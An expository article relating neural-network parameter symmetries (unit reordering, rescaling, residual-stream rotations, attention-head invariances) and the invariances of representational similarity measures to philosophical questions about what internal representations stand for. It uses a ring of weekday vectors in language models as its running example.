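# Symmetries of a neural network and indeterminacy in what it represents

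## What are the vehicle and the target of a representation, and what can vary in each?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by applying a long series of simple arithmetic steps to lists of numbers. Training adjusts the steps until the outputs are good. The computation between input and output is hard to interpret, and researchers who try usually speak of representations, saying for example that one internal pattern stands for Monday and another for the colour red.

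An engineer can rewrite a trained network in many ways, such as by listing its units in a different order, without changing what the network does. Mathematicians call such a change a symmetry. Philosophers speak of indeterminacy when an internal pattern matches several things in the world equally well, so that it is unclear which of them the pattern represents. Because both look like a freedom to relabel, one may seem to be evidence for the other. Judging whether it is requires a few terms from linear algebra and the philosophy of mind.

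### Layers, activation vectors and bases

The units of a network, also called neurons, are arranged in layers. For each input, every unit in a layer takes on a number called its activation, and the list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector. The weights, which are numbers learned in training, determine how the activations in one layer produce those in the next. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers also share a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

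An activation vector from a layer with n units is usually pictured as a point in an n-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit (Williams 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). Points can lie near one another or far apart, and a group of them can form a line, a cluster or a ring.

A basis is a set of axes used to give points coordinates. One axis per unit is the obvious choice, but there are others. If a point in a plane has coordinates (3, 4) and we turn the axes until the first one passes through it, its coordinates become (5, 0). The point has not moved, and its distance from the origin is still 5. Similarly, turning the axes for a whole cloud of points changes their coordinates but not the distances and angles among them.

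### Vehicle, target and interpretation

Machine learning engineers use "representation" for any internal encoding of data that a model can operate on, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Engineers don't usually explain what determines what an encoding is about, but philosophers of mind want that explanation. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes mental representations as physical things with meaning, and uses "content" for the objects, properties and conditions that a representation is about. The physical thing is the vehicle, and the object, property or domain it is about is the target.

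Printed words show that vehicle and target can vary separately. "Monday" and "lundi" are different vehicles with the same target. Ignoring capitalization, "gift" is one vehicle with two targets, a present for an English reader and poison for a German reader. The two readers differ in their interpretation, the map that assigns a target to each vehicle. *The Structure of Analog Representation* (2023) likewise distinguishes a system's "interpretation function" from its vehicles and its contents.

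Any assignment of targets to vehicles is an interpretation, but it is hard to explain what makes one interpretation right for a given system. Shea calls this the content question, and there is no agreed answer to it. For printed words, the thoughts of the people who use them can determine which interpretation is right. A network has no such reader inside it, and explaining what thoughts represent by appealing to further thoughts would leave those further thoughts unexplained.

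It is not obvious what the vehicles in a language model are. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that the weights store some content, the activation vectors carry other content, and both directions and distances within the activations may represent content. For a simple example, it is enough to take whole activation vectors as the vehicles.

### The structural account

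One family of answers to the content question, the structural account, holds that internal states can represent in roughly the way a map does. The dots on a map of Europe have the same pattern of distances as the cities they stand for, on a much smaller scale. According to this account, representation rests at least in part on relations among the vehicles mirroring relations among the targets.

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the mirroring an exact form, following Shea. Let V be a relation among the vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between the two sides if some function f maps the vehicles onto the worldly things in such a way that, for any two vehicles v and w,

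V(v, w) if and only if H(f(v), f(w)).

"Onto" means that every worldly thing has at least one vehicle. The function f is an interpretation in the sense above that also preserves relations. V and H can be different sorts of relation. Williams gives the example of place cells in the rat's hippocampus, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in a particular spot. Cells for adjacent spots have strong excitatory connections, so the pattern of connection strengths between cells mirrors the pattern of nearness between spots.

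A relation-preserving map of this kind is a homomorphism, and several vehicles may share a target under it. If each vehicle has its own target, the map is one-to-one and is called an isomorphism, a special case of homomorphism. Mallory once defined structural representation through a form of isomorphism, but gave that up because he saw no reason to forbid redundancy in a system of representation. An argument in Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* changed his mind. Maley maps from target to vehicle instead, so a homomorphism lets many targets share a vehicle. Maley's example is a thermometer whose column rises only in one-degree steps, so that a range of temperatures shares a single height. Artiga's direction, from vehicle to target, suits networks better because a language model typically has many slightly different internal states for the same day or city.

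Correspondences are very easy to find, a worry that goes back at least to the mathematician Max Newman in 1928. Most defenders of the structural account therefore also require the system to use the correspondence. Williams quotes Lee and Calder's summary of the consensus, which is that the system undertakes some task, the outcome depends on a component that structurally resembles the items the task concerns, and success depends on how closely it resembles them. For example, if a rat finds its way by an internal map, a more distorted map should lead to more wrong turns.

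Artiga distinguishes two main readings of "use." On the weaker one, the system relies on each vehicle matching its own target. A cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a bat's ultrasound is present meets this condition, but hardly anyone would call it a map. On the stronger one, the system also relies on the relations among the vehicles, as a traveller relies on the distances between dots on a map to get from Paris to Berlin. Artiga doubts that either reading, or any of several stricter ones, can support everything defenders of the account want from it. Mallory takes the stronger line for language models, arguing that a relation between vehicles represents something only if some operation in the network acts on that relation. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare vectors, perform such an operation when they compute dot products (a standard measure of how much two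 vectors point the same way).

### Seven days in a ring

The days of the week are a convenient test case because they are few and cyclic. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days arranged in a circle, in calendar order and near the corners of a heptagon, inside the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activation vectors into sums of a few recurring directions, then grouped directions that pointed similar ways and looked at two-dimensional projections of each group. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, the directions along which the points vary second and third most. The first component mostly tracked the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

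Such circles may come more from patterns in language than from any particular model. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together in text depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them. They prove that a simple model that learns one vector per word from these counts will place the months on a closed loop, and they find matching shapes in large language models.

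A model may have the circle without using it. GPT-2 has it but solved only 8 of 49 problems of the type "two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which do better, Engels and colleagues replaced one day's position on the circle with another's. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire state, which is good evidence that later steps take the day from the circle. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative, adds in ordinary base ten and then converts the result, rather than moving round the circle. For six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It handles weekdays the same way. Allowing for the difference between the models, the two results suggest use in Artiga's weaker sense. The model needs each point to match its day, but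 for this task it does not seem to need the relations among the points.

The real ring is also uneven. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the activation vectors for each day of the week. The averages for neighbouring days were about 44° to 60° apart, whereas an even ring would space them 360/7, or about 51°, apart. The shortest round trip through all seven did follow calendar order, but they could not find any meaning in the arcs between days. Engels and colleagues had seen "very early" move a day's vector towards the day before, which hinted that the ring tracks time continuously. Gupta and colleagues saw such shifts too, but clock times moved the vector by 6.3° at most, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. When they moved a day's vector halfway towards its neighbour, the hour that the model predicted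 for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. These results favour seven separate states over a continuous circle.

Vectors for the same day vary considerably around those seven averages. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues measured a spread of 0.65 of the ring's radius among vectors for the same day, mostly because the preceding words shift the vectors for all seven days together. An accurate account of the model would need a homomorphism that maps many vehicles to each day.

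The idealised ring leaves all this out. It consists of exactly seven activation vectors, v₀ to v₆, evenly spaced around a circle. On the natural interpretation, v₀ stands for Monday, v₁ for Tuesday, and so on through to v₆ for Sunday. Let V be the relation "is the next point anticlockwise from" and H the relation "is the day after". Then v₁ is the next point anticlockwise from v₀, just as Tuesday is the day after Monday, and the match holds all the way round, including the step from Sunday back to Monday. Because each vector also stands for a different day, the map from vectors to days is an isomorphism. How a network uses the vectors is a further fact, which one can add to the example or leave out.

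### Two questions about the ring

*Which coordinates describe the ring?* If the origin is at the centre of the ring and the first axis runs through v₀, then in the plane of the ring v₀ has coordinates (1, 0) and v₁ has roughly (0.62, 0.78). Turning the axes anticlockwise by a seventh of a circle gives v₁ the coordinates (1, 0) and v₀ roughly (0.62, −0.78). This changes every vector's coordinates but doesn't move the ring. In a real network, the ring sits in a space with far more than two axes, and one can also list the same axes in a different order. If an engineer makes matching changes to the weights that read and write these coordinates, the network can behave exactly as before.

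*What does each point on the ring stand for?* The interpretation can also change while the vectors and the axes stay the same. We could shift every day by one, so that v₀ stands for Tuesday and v₆ for Monday, and the next point round would still stand for the next day. We could also replace the days with the seven note letters of Western music, A to G, which begin again at A. In practice, different domains do have the same cyclic form. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) covers both a circle of months and, in vectors learned for musical chords, the circle of fifths, which arranges the twelve keys in a ring. Those are separate sets of vectors, but an unlabelled ring of twelve points would fit either domain.

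Four changes fall under the two questions as follows.

| Change | Effect on the idealised ring | Question it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | Each vector has the same numbers, listed in a different order | In which coordinates is the ring written? |
| Rotating the coordinates | Each vector has new numbers; distances and angles stay the same | In which coordinates is the ring written? |
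| Shifting every day by one | The vectors stay as they are; v₀ goes from Monday to Tuesday, v₁ from Tuesday to Wednesday, and so on | What does each point on the ring stand for? |
| Swapping the days for another seven-member cycle | The vectors stay as they are; v₀ goes from Monday to the note A, v₁ from Tuesday to B, and so on | What does each point on the ring stand for? |

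## Which changes to weights and coordinates leave a network's behaviour the same?

When an engineer turns the axes used to describe the ring of days, suitable changes to the weights can cancel the effect on the network's output. The range of changes that can be cancelled in this way depends on the arithmetic the network performs at each point. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known cases. In the strictest sense it defines, a parameter symmetry is a change of weights that leaves the network's output the same for every possible input, and only this kind leaves behaviour the same. The survey also discusses weaker kinds, such as changes that preserve only the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For instance, if the loss depends only on dot products between output vectors, rotating all the outputs together preserves the loss but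 changes the outputs.

### Reordering the units of a hidden layer

A hidden layer is a layer of units between input and output. A network with one hidden layer turns an input x into an output y in two steps:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

y = W₂h + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are biases, which are learned constants. The function σ is an elementwise nonlinearity, meaning that the network applies it to each number in the list separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero.

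Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Its transpose Pᵀ restores the original order, so PᵀP is the identity. Now replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Leaving out b₂, which stays as it is, the output becomes

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁).

The first equality holds because σ acts the same way on every entry, so applying it before or after the reordering gives the same result. The argument works for any weights and any input.

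For example, suppose a network has input (x₁, x₂) and two ReLU units. Unit A computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), unit B computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is 2A − B. For the input (3, −1), A is 3 and B is 4, so the output is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. If we list B before A, the rows of W₁ swap, the biases go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the outgoing weights go from (2, −1) to (−1, 2). The activation vector changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), but the output is still −4 + 2 × 3 = 2.

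The n units in a layer can be ordered in n! ways without changing the network's behaviour. Reordering them is a compensated change, in which the weights that write and read a set of coordinates change together with the coordinates, so that the effects cancel.

### Rescaling and sign flips

ReLU also allows continuous changes, because ReLU(λz) = λReLU(z) for any positive number λ. We can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ without changing the network's output. With λ = 10, unit A's activation for the input (3, −1) rises from 3 to 30, its outgoing weight falls from 2 to 0.2, and it still contributes 6 to the output. Each unit can have its own λ. Unlike reordering, this rescaling changes the distances between activation vectors. A negative λ would not work, since ReLU(−3) is 0, while −ReLU(3) is −3.

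The nonlinearity tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. It flattens out for large inputs, so rescaling fails. But because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the network's behaviour the same. Combined with reordering, this gives a layer of n tanh units 2ⁿ × n! equivalent settings.

### Why a general rotation fails at a nonlinearity

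If the hidden layer had no nonlinearity, far more changes to the weights would leave the network's behaviour the same. We could replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹ for any invertible matrix R, because R⁻¹ and R would cancel. An online notebook page, *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), compares this with the "rotation problem" of factor analysis, a statistical method in which a set of hidden factors and a rotated version of it fit the data equally well.

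Rotating the inputs to an elementwise nonlinearity and reversing the rotation afterwards can change a network's behaviour. An example is inserting the rotation R that sends (3, 4) to (5, 0) before the ReLU in the two-unit network and applying Rᵀ after it.

| Input | Values before ReLU | Output | Rotated values before ReLU | Output of the rotated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | (3, 4) | 2 | (5, 0) | 2 |
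| (−1, 3) | (3, −4) | 6 | (−1.4, −4.8) | 0 |
| (−2, 2) | (1, −4) | 2 | (−2.6, −3.2) | 0 |

The rotated network gets (3, −1) right only because the ReLU changes nothing there, with or without the rotation. For the other two inputs, the rotation makes both values negative and the ReLU turns them into (0, 0). The original network gives these inputs different outputs, 6 and 2, but in the rotated network they have the same hidden state, so no choice of outgoing weights could produce different outputs for them.

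In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) looked for every invertible matrix A that can pass through a given nonlinearity σ, meaning that some matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z. For ReLU, these are exactly the reorderings combined with positive rescalings. For the sigmoid, they are only the reorderings. An engineer can still rotate the activations after the nonlinearity and undo the rotation in the next matrix, but the earlier weights cannot absorb that rotation, so it has to stay in the program as an extra step, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out for transformers.

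### Rotating the residual stream

A transformer alternates attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward blocks, which apply a hidden layer at each position. Both kinds multiply the residual stream by weight matrices, apply nonlinear operations to the result, and add their output back to the stream through another matrix. Because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the stream itself, its coordinates can be rotated without changing the network's behaviour, provided the matrices are adjusted to match.

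Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity. Such matrices rotate or reflect vectors and preserve lengths and angles. To replace every stream vector x with Qx, we change the weights as follows.

| Part of the transformer | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, which turns each word (or piece of a word) and its position into a starting vector | W_E | QW_E |
| Matrices that read the stream (queries, keys, values, input to the feed-forward layer) | W_in | W_inQᵀ |
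| Matrices that write to the stream (attention output, feed-forward output), with their biases | W_out, b_out | QW_out, Qb_out |
| Unembedding, which turns the final vector into scores for the next word | W_U | W_UQᵀ |

A reading matrix now receives Qx and computes W_inQᵀQx = W_inx, so all the numbers inside the block are unchanged. Biases inside the block need no change. A block that used to write u to the stream now writes Qu, and the sum is Qx + Qu = Q(x + u). The stream therefore stays rotated by Q up to the last layer, where W_UQᵀQx = W_Ux gives the same prediction. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves this as a theorem. The paper writes activations as rows, so its matrices multiply from the other side.

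All the layers must share one Q, because the residual stream adds up vectors from different layers, which must be in the same coordinates. This constraint doesn't apply inside the blocks. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, count the sets of coordinates that can be reordered independently in various networks. GPT-2 Small has 301: one for the residual stream (768 coordinates), twelve for the feed-forward layers (3,072 each), and 288 inside the attention heads (64 each).

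Suppose the ring of days lies in the residual stream and a later unit has reading weights (1, 0) in the plane of the ring. The unit reads 1 from Monday's vector, (1, 0), and 0.62 from Tuesday's, (0.62, 0.78). Turning the axes by a seventh of a circle changes the vectors' coordinates to (0.62, −0.78) and (1, 0), and the matching change turns the unit's weights into (0.62, −0.78). The unit still reads 0.62² + 0.78² ≈ 1 from Monday and 0.62 from Tuesday.

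### What the normalization step allows

Transformers usually normalize the stream vector before a block uses it, and this can interfere with the rotation. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) analyses RMSNorm, the simpler form of normalization. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate), then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain.

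Rotating a vector doesn't affect the division, because the root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which rotation preserves. But rotating before applying the gains can change the length of the result. With gains of 2 and 1, and leaving the division aside, (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), which has length 7.2. If we first rotate (3, 4) to (5, 0), the gains turn it into (10, 0), which has length 10, so no rotation takes one result to the other. We can avoid this by multiplying the gains into the next reading matrix and setting them all to 1. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains, the reading matrix becomes W_inGQᵀ.

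LayerNorm, the older version, also subtracts the coordinates' average from each coordinate. This takes (3, 4) to (−0.5, 0.5) and the rotated vector (5, 0) to (2.5, −2.5), which is five times as long. Subtracting the average removes the part of the vector along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). A general rotation moves that direction, so rotating the vector first changes what LayerNorm removes.

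*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) handles this by allowing only rotations that leave the all-ones vector unchanged. Ashkboos and colleagues instead absorb the subtraction into the weights, by removing the average in advance from everything that the embedding and the writing matrices put into the stream. The stream vector then always has an average of zero, so LayerNorm's subtraction does nothing, and they can replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm and use any Q. The network's function stays the same, but this method replaces an operation in the program as well as changing weights, so it is not quite a parameter symmetry of the original network. If we loaded the rotated weights into a program that still used LayerNorm, LayerNorm would remove the wrong direction.

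Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation on a real model, partly because trained transformers tend to favour some axes although in theory the axes are arbitrary. They trained a transformer with a form of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, then multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by a random rotation or its transpose. The loss was about 3.02 before rotation, and rounding error from the rotations raised it slightly on average. This increase was much smaller than the differences in loss between training runs with different random starting weights.

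### Inside an attention head

Each attention block contains several heads that work separately. For a position with stream vector x, a head computes a query q = W_Qx. It also computes a key k = W_Ky for each position it can draw on, where y is that position's stream vector. The dot product of q and k is a score. The softmax function turns the scores for one query into positive weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors W_Vy, then writes the result to the stream through an output matrix W_O.

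Because the head uses queries and keys only through their dot products, we can apply any invertible matrix S to the queries and a matching one to the keys. Replace W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with (S⁻¹)ᵀW_K. The score becomes

(Sq)ᵀ(S⁻¹)ᵀk = qᵀSᵀ(S⁻¹)ᵀk = qᵀk.

For example, let q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), whose dot product is 5. The shear that adds the second coordinate to the first sends q to (3, 2). The matching change subtracts the key's first coordinate from its second, which sends k to (3, −2). The dot product is still 9 − 4 = 5. If the queries and keys have biases, Morrow (2026) shows in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that the biases must change by the same matrices.

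The values have a similar symmetry. Applying a linear map before or after taking a weighted average gives the same result, so we can replace W_V with SW_V and W_O with W_O S⁻¹ for any invertible S. S can differ from the matrix used for the queries and keys, and each head can have its own pair of matrices. We can also swap whole heads if we move all four of each head's matrices together.

Morrow counts the redundancy this creates. In a head of width D that reads a stream of width E, the query and key matrices hold 2DE weights, of which D² make no independent difference. In GPT-2 Small, D is 64 and E is 768, so 4,096 of each head's 98,304 query and key weights are redundant, or 1 in 24. If a single head were as wide as the stream, half of its query and key weights would be redundant.

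Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these changes don't affect the residual stream. Which transformations of an internal vector preserve the network's behaviour therefore depends on where the vector is in the network. A residual stream vector allows a shared rotation, whereas a query in a head like GPT-2's allows any invertible map.

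Many recent models restrict the queries and keys further through rotary position encoding, or RoPE. This divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle that grows with the position in the text, with a different speed for each pair. If R(m) is the turn at position m, the score between positions m and n is

(R(m)q)ᵀR(n)k = qᵀR(n − m)k,

so it depends on how far apart the positions are. After the change by S, the expression in the middle is SᵀR(n − m)(S⁻¹)ᵀ, and this must equal R(n − m) for every distance. That happens only if S gives the same result whether we apply it before or after the turn.

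With RoPE, the only changes to a head's queries and keys that preserve its behaviour are one rotation and one positive rescaling for each pair of coordinates, according to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026). Mixing coordinates from two pairs would change the behaviour because the pairs turn at different speeds, and so would stretching one coordinate in a pair more than the other. For a head of width 64, the allowed changes to queries and keys therefore have 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. RoPE doesn't act on the values, so it doesn't restrict changes to them. In models where several query heads share one set of keys and values, those heads must also share the matching changes.

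### Equivalences that hold only for particular weights

The symmetries so far hold whatever values the weights have, but other equivalences need special values. Suppose unit B in the two-unit network had the same incoming weights and bias as unit A. The output would be 2A − A = A, and changing the outgoing weights from (2, −1) to (1, 0) or (5, −4) would leave it the same. With the actual weights, either replacement would change the output. Similarly, if a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, its outgoing weights can take any values.

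Researchers call such extra equivalences hidden symmetries. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce them and shows that, in many architectures, a sizeable region of weight settings has none. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, show that a region with no hidden symmetries exists in every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units. In that region, the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. The number of independent ways the function can vary is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one rescaling that leaves the function unchanged. The two-unit network has nine parameters, counting a bias on the output, so its function can vary in seven independent ways.

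Hidden symmetries can also occur in networks without wasted units like the copy of unit A. Grillo and Montúfar construct a region of weight settings in which no smaller version of the network could compute the same function, but the weights can still vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing that function.

Equivalent networks can have different numbers of layers. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses such a pair to show that symmetries within single layers cannot account for every equivalence. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), which has two hidden layers, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has one, both limit a number x to the range from 0 to 1.

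Zhao and colleagues cite results from the early 1990s that, under certain conditions, a tanh network's function determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips. For ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer, however, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that there is still no general description of all the equivalent settings. The known symmetries therefore give only a lower limit on how many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour.

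### The same rotation without compensation

Changing activations without changing the weights that multiply them is an intervention on the computation, and it normally changes what the network does. In the two-unit network, swapping the activations 3 and 4 without swapping the outgoing weights gives 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 instead of 2 × 3 − 4 = 2.

On the ring, the same matrix Q can preserve the network's behaviour or change it, depending on whether the weights change to match. The turn gave Tuesday's vector Monday's old coordinates, but the matching change of weights kept the later unit's reading at 0.62. If the unit's weights stay at (1, 0), its reading for Tuesday becomes 1, as it was for Monday before the turn. If later layers take the day only from this plane, they will then respond to Tuesday as they previously did to Monday. Engels and colleagues made this kind of intervention when they swapped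 one day's position for another's.

Godfrey and colleagues tested how well later layers can learn to compensate for a change in the values they receive. They took a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy and changed the values just before one of its ReLU layers, using either a random reordering with positive rescaling or a random rotation. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the remaining layers for 50 more passes through the data. Accuracy fell much less after the reordering and rescaling, which later layers can compensate for exactly, than after the rotation, which they can't.

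Some changes leave behaviour the same even if no other weights are adjusted to compensate. In a head without RoPE, adding the same vector to every key adds the same amount to all the scores for a given query, and adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. Morrow concludes that a key bias has no effect in such a head. In a transformer that applies RMSNorm before every read, we could also double everything written to the residual stream without changing the reading weights, because RMSNorm divides out the overall scale. So whether a change of activations affects behaviour depends on what the rest of the network does with them.

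### Uses in compression and merging

Engineers use these symmetries because equivalent networks can differ in how easy they are to compress or combine. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the residual stream so that its axes line up with the directions in which the activations vary most, which preserves the function exactly. They then delete the axes along which the activations vary least, which does change the function. With up to 25% of their parameters removed, Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their original performance on a set of tasks, and the smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove unusually large activation values, so that the model's numbers can be stored and processed with only 4 bits each.

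Merging means combining the weights of two trained models into one, for example by averaging them. If the models differ only in the order of their hidden units, the average can still behave differently from both. The two-unit network and its reordered copy both output 2 for the input (3, −1). If we average their weights entry by entry, both hidden units become ReLU(x₁ + 0.5), both outgoing weights become 0.5, and the output for that input is 3.5. Putting the units in the same order first would make the average identical to the original network.

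Researchers often compare two separately trained models by testing every mixture on the straight line between their weights. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), performance along this line typically breaks down with the raw weights but often holds up after accounting for symmetries. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) aligned pairs of GPT-2 models and pairs of image transformers by finding one orthogonal matrix for the residual stream, a reordering for each feed-forward layer and a matching of attention heads. They found straight paths along which the loss rose little or not at all.

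A combination of two networks can perform well even if the networks are not exact copies up to a symmetry. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale the units, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points at most layers. Accuracy was noticeably higher when the connecting layer could apply any linear map, so the two networks' units differed by more than order and scale.

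## What do measures of representational similarity ignore?

Separately trained networks rarely have matching units, so researchers learn little about whether two networks process inputs in similar ways by comparing their activations number by number. Similarity measures therefore ignore some differences between two sets of activations. A measure is invariant to a change if that change never affects the score. The common measures have different invariances, and these often don't match the changes that leave a network's behaviour the same.

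### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, is a standard method in neuroscience, and Laakso and Cottrell had already compared artificial networks in a similar way in 2000. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe it in three steps:

1. Give both systems the same inputs and record an activation vector for each input.
2. Within each system, measure the distance between the vectors for every pair of inputs. This gives one table of distances per system.
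3. Correlate the two tables, entry by entry.

RSA pairs only the inputs to the two systems, not their units, so the systems can have different numbers of units, and one of them can be a brain region.

For example, the two-unit ReLU network from the previous section maps the inputs (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−2, 2) to the hidden activations (3, 4), (3, 0) and (1, 0). The rotation that sends (3, 4) to (5, 0) sends the other two to (1.8, −2.4) and (0.6, −0.8).

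| Pair of inputs | Original activations | Distance | Rotated activations | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) and (−1, 3) | (3, 4) and (3, 0) | 4 | (5, 0) and (1.8, −2.4) | 4 |
| (3, −1) and (−2, 2) | (3, 4) and (1, 0) | 4.47 | (5, 0) and (0.6, −0.8) | 4.47 |
| (−1, 3) and (−2, 2) | (3, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | (1.8, −2.4) and (0.6, −0.8) | 2 |

The distances agree exactly, so the correlation between the tables is 1. But no choice of weights would make this ReLU layer produce the rotated activations, because ReLU never outputs a negative number.

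Now suppose we scale up unit A tenfold, with the matching change to its outgoing weight. The activations become (30, 4), (30, 0) and (10, 0), and the distances become 4, 20.4 and 20. Their correlation with the original distances is −0.32. RSA therefore gives a perfect score to a change that the layer's weights cannot absorb and a negative score to one that they can. (A real study would use many more than three inputs.)

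These results depend on ordinary (Euclidean) distance. Kriegeskorte and Kievit mention another popular choice, the correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two activation vectors. The correlation distance can change under rotation because, like LayerNorm, it subtracts each vector's average from its entries. In the example, the second number is larger than the first in (3, 4) and smaller in (3, 0), so the correlation is −1 and the correlation distance is 2. After the rotation, the second number is smaller in both vectors, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. This is an extreme case, because with only two units the correlation must be 1 or −1.

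### Three other measures

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares tables of dot products instead of distances. Let X be a matrix of activations with one row for each input and one column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average, and let Y be the same for the other system. The linear version used by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

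CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The matrix YᵀX relates units to units, but Kornblith and colleagues show that ‖YᵀX‖² equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot products between inputs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) accordingly describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between two such tables. The score runs from 0 to 1.

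If Y is a rotated copy of X, so that Y = XQ for an orthogonal matrix Q, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ and CKA is 1. CKA is about 0.49 for the network with unit A scaled up tenfold. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another way of comparing two inputs. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proves that its corrected forms of CKA and RSA are unchanged by rotation if the chosen comparison between inputs is also unchanged.

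Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings XQ as close as possible to Y, and the distance that remains is the Procrustes distance. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, after suitable normalization, this distance limits the average difference between the results of decoding from the two systems. The distance depends on overall scale, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out, but a related measure based on the angle between the aligned sets does not.

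Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, takes a weighted sum of the units in each system and chooses the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds more pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to the activations doesn't change the score, because CCA can adjust the weights to compensate.

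| Measure | Reordering the units | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Score can change |
| RSA with correlation distance | Ignores | Score can change | Ignores | Score can change |
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Score can change |
| Procrustes distance | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores only after normalization | Score can change |
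| CCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

The entries for RSA assume the researcher compares the two tables by correlation. A researcher who cares about individual units can use a stricter measure, such as the one in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), which matches units with units and so does not ignore rotation.

### Who decides what to ignore?

The analyst has to choose a measure's invariances to suit the question. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the example of word vectors whose axes have meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". A rotation would mix the scales, so a measure that ignores rotation would be a poor choice there.

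Kornblith and colleagues discuss an argument for ignoring every invertible linear map, as CCA does. The next layer usually first multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, which could undo any such map, so the map seems to make no difference to how the network operates. They object that such a measure becomes useless when there are too few inputs. Once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, all sets of activations whose vectors are linearly independent get the same score. In the three-input example, an invertible linear map and a shift can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA gives every pair of triangles a perfect score.

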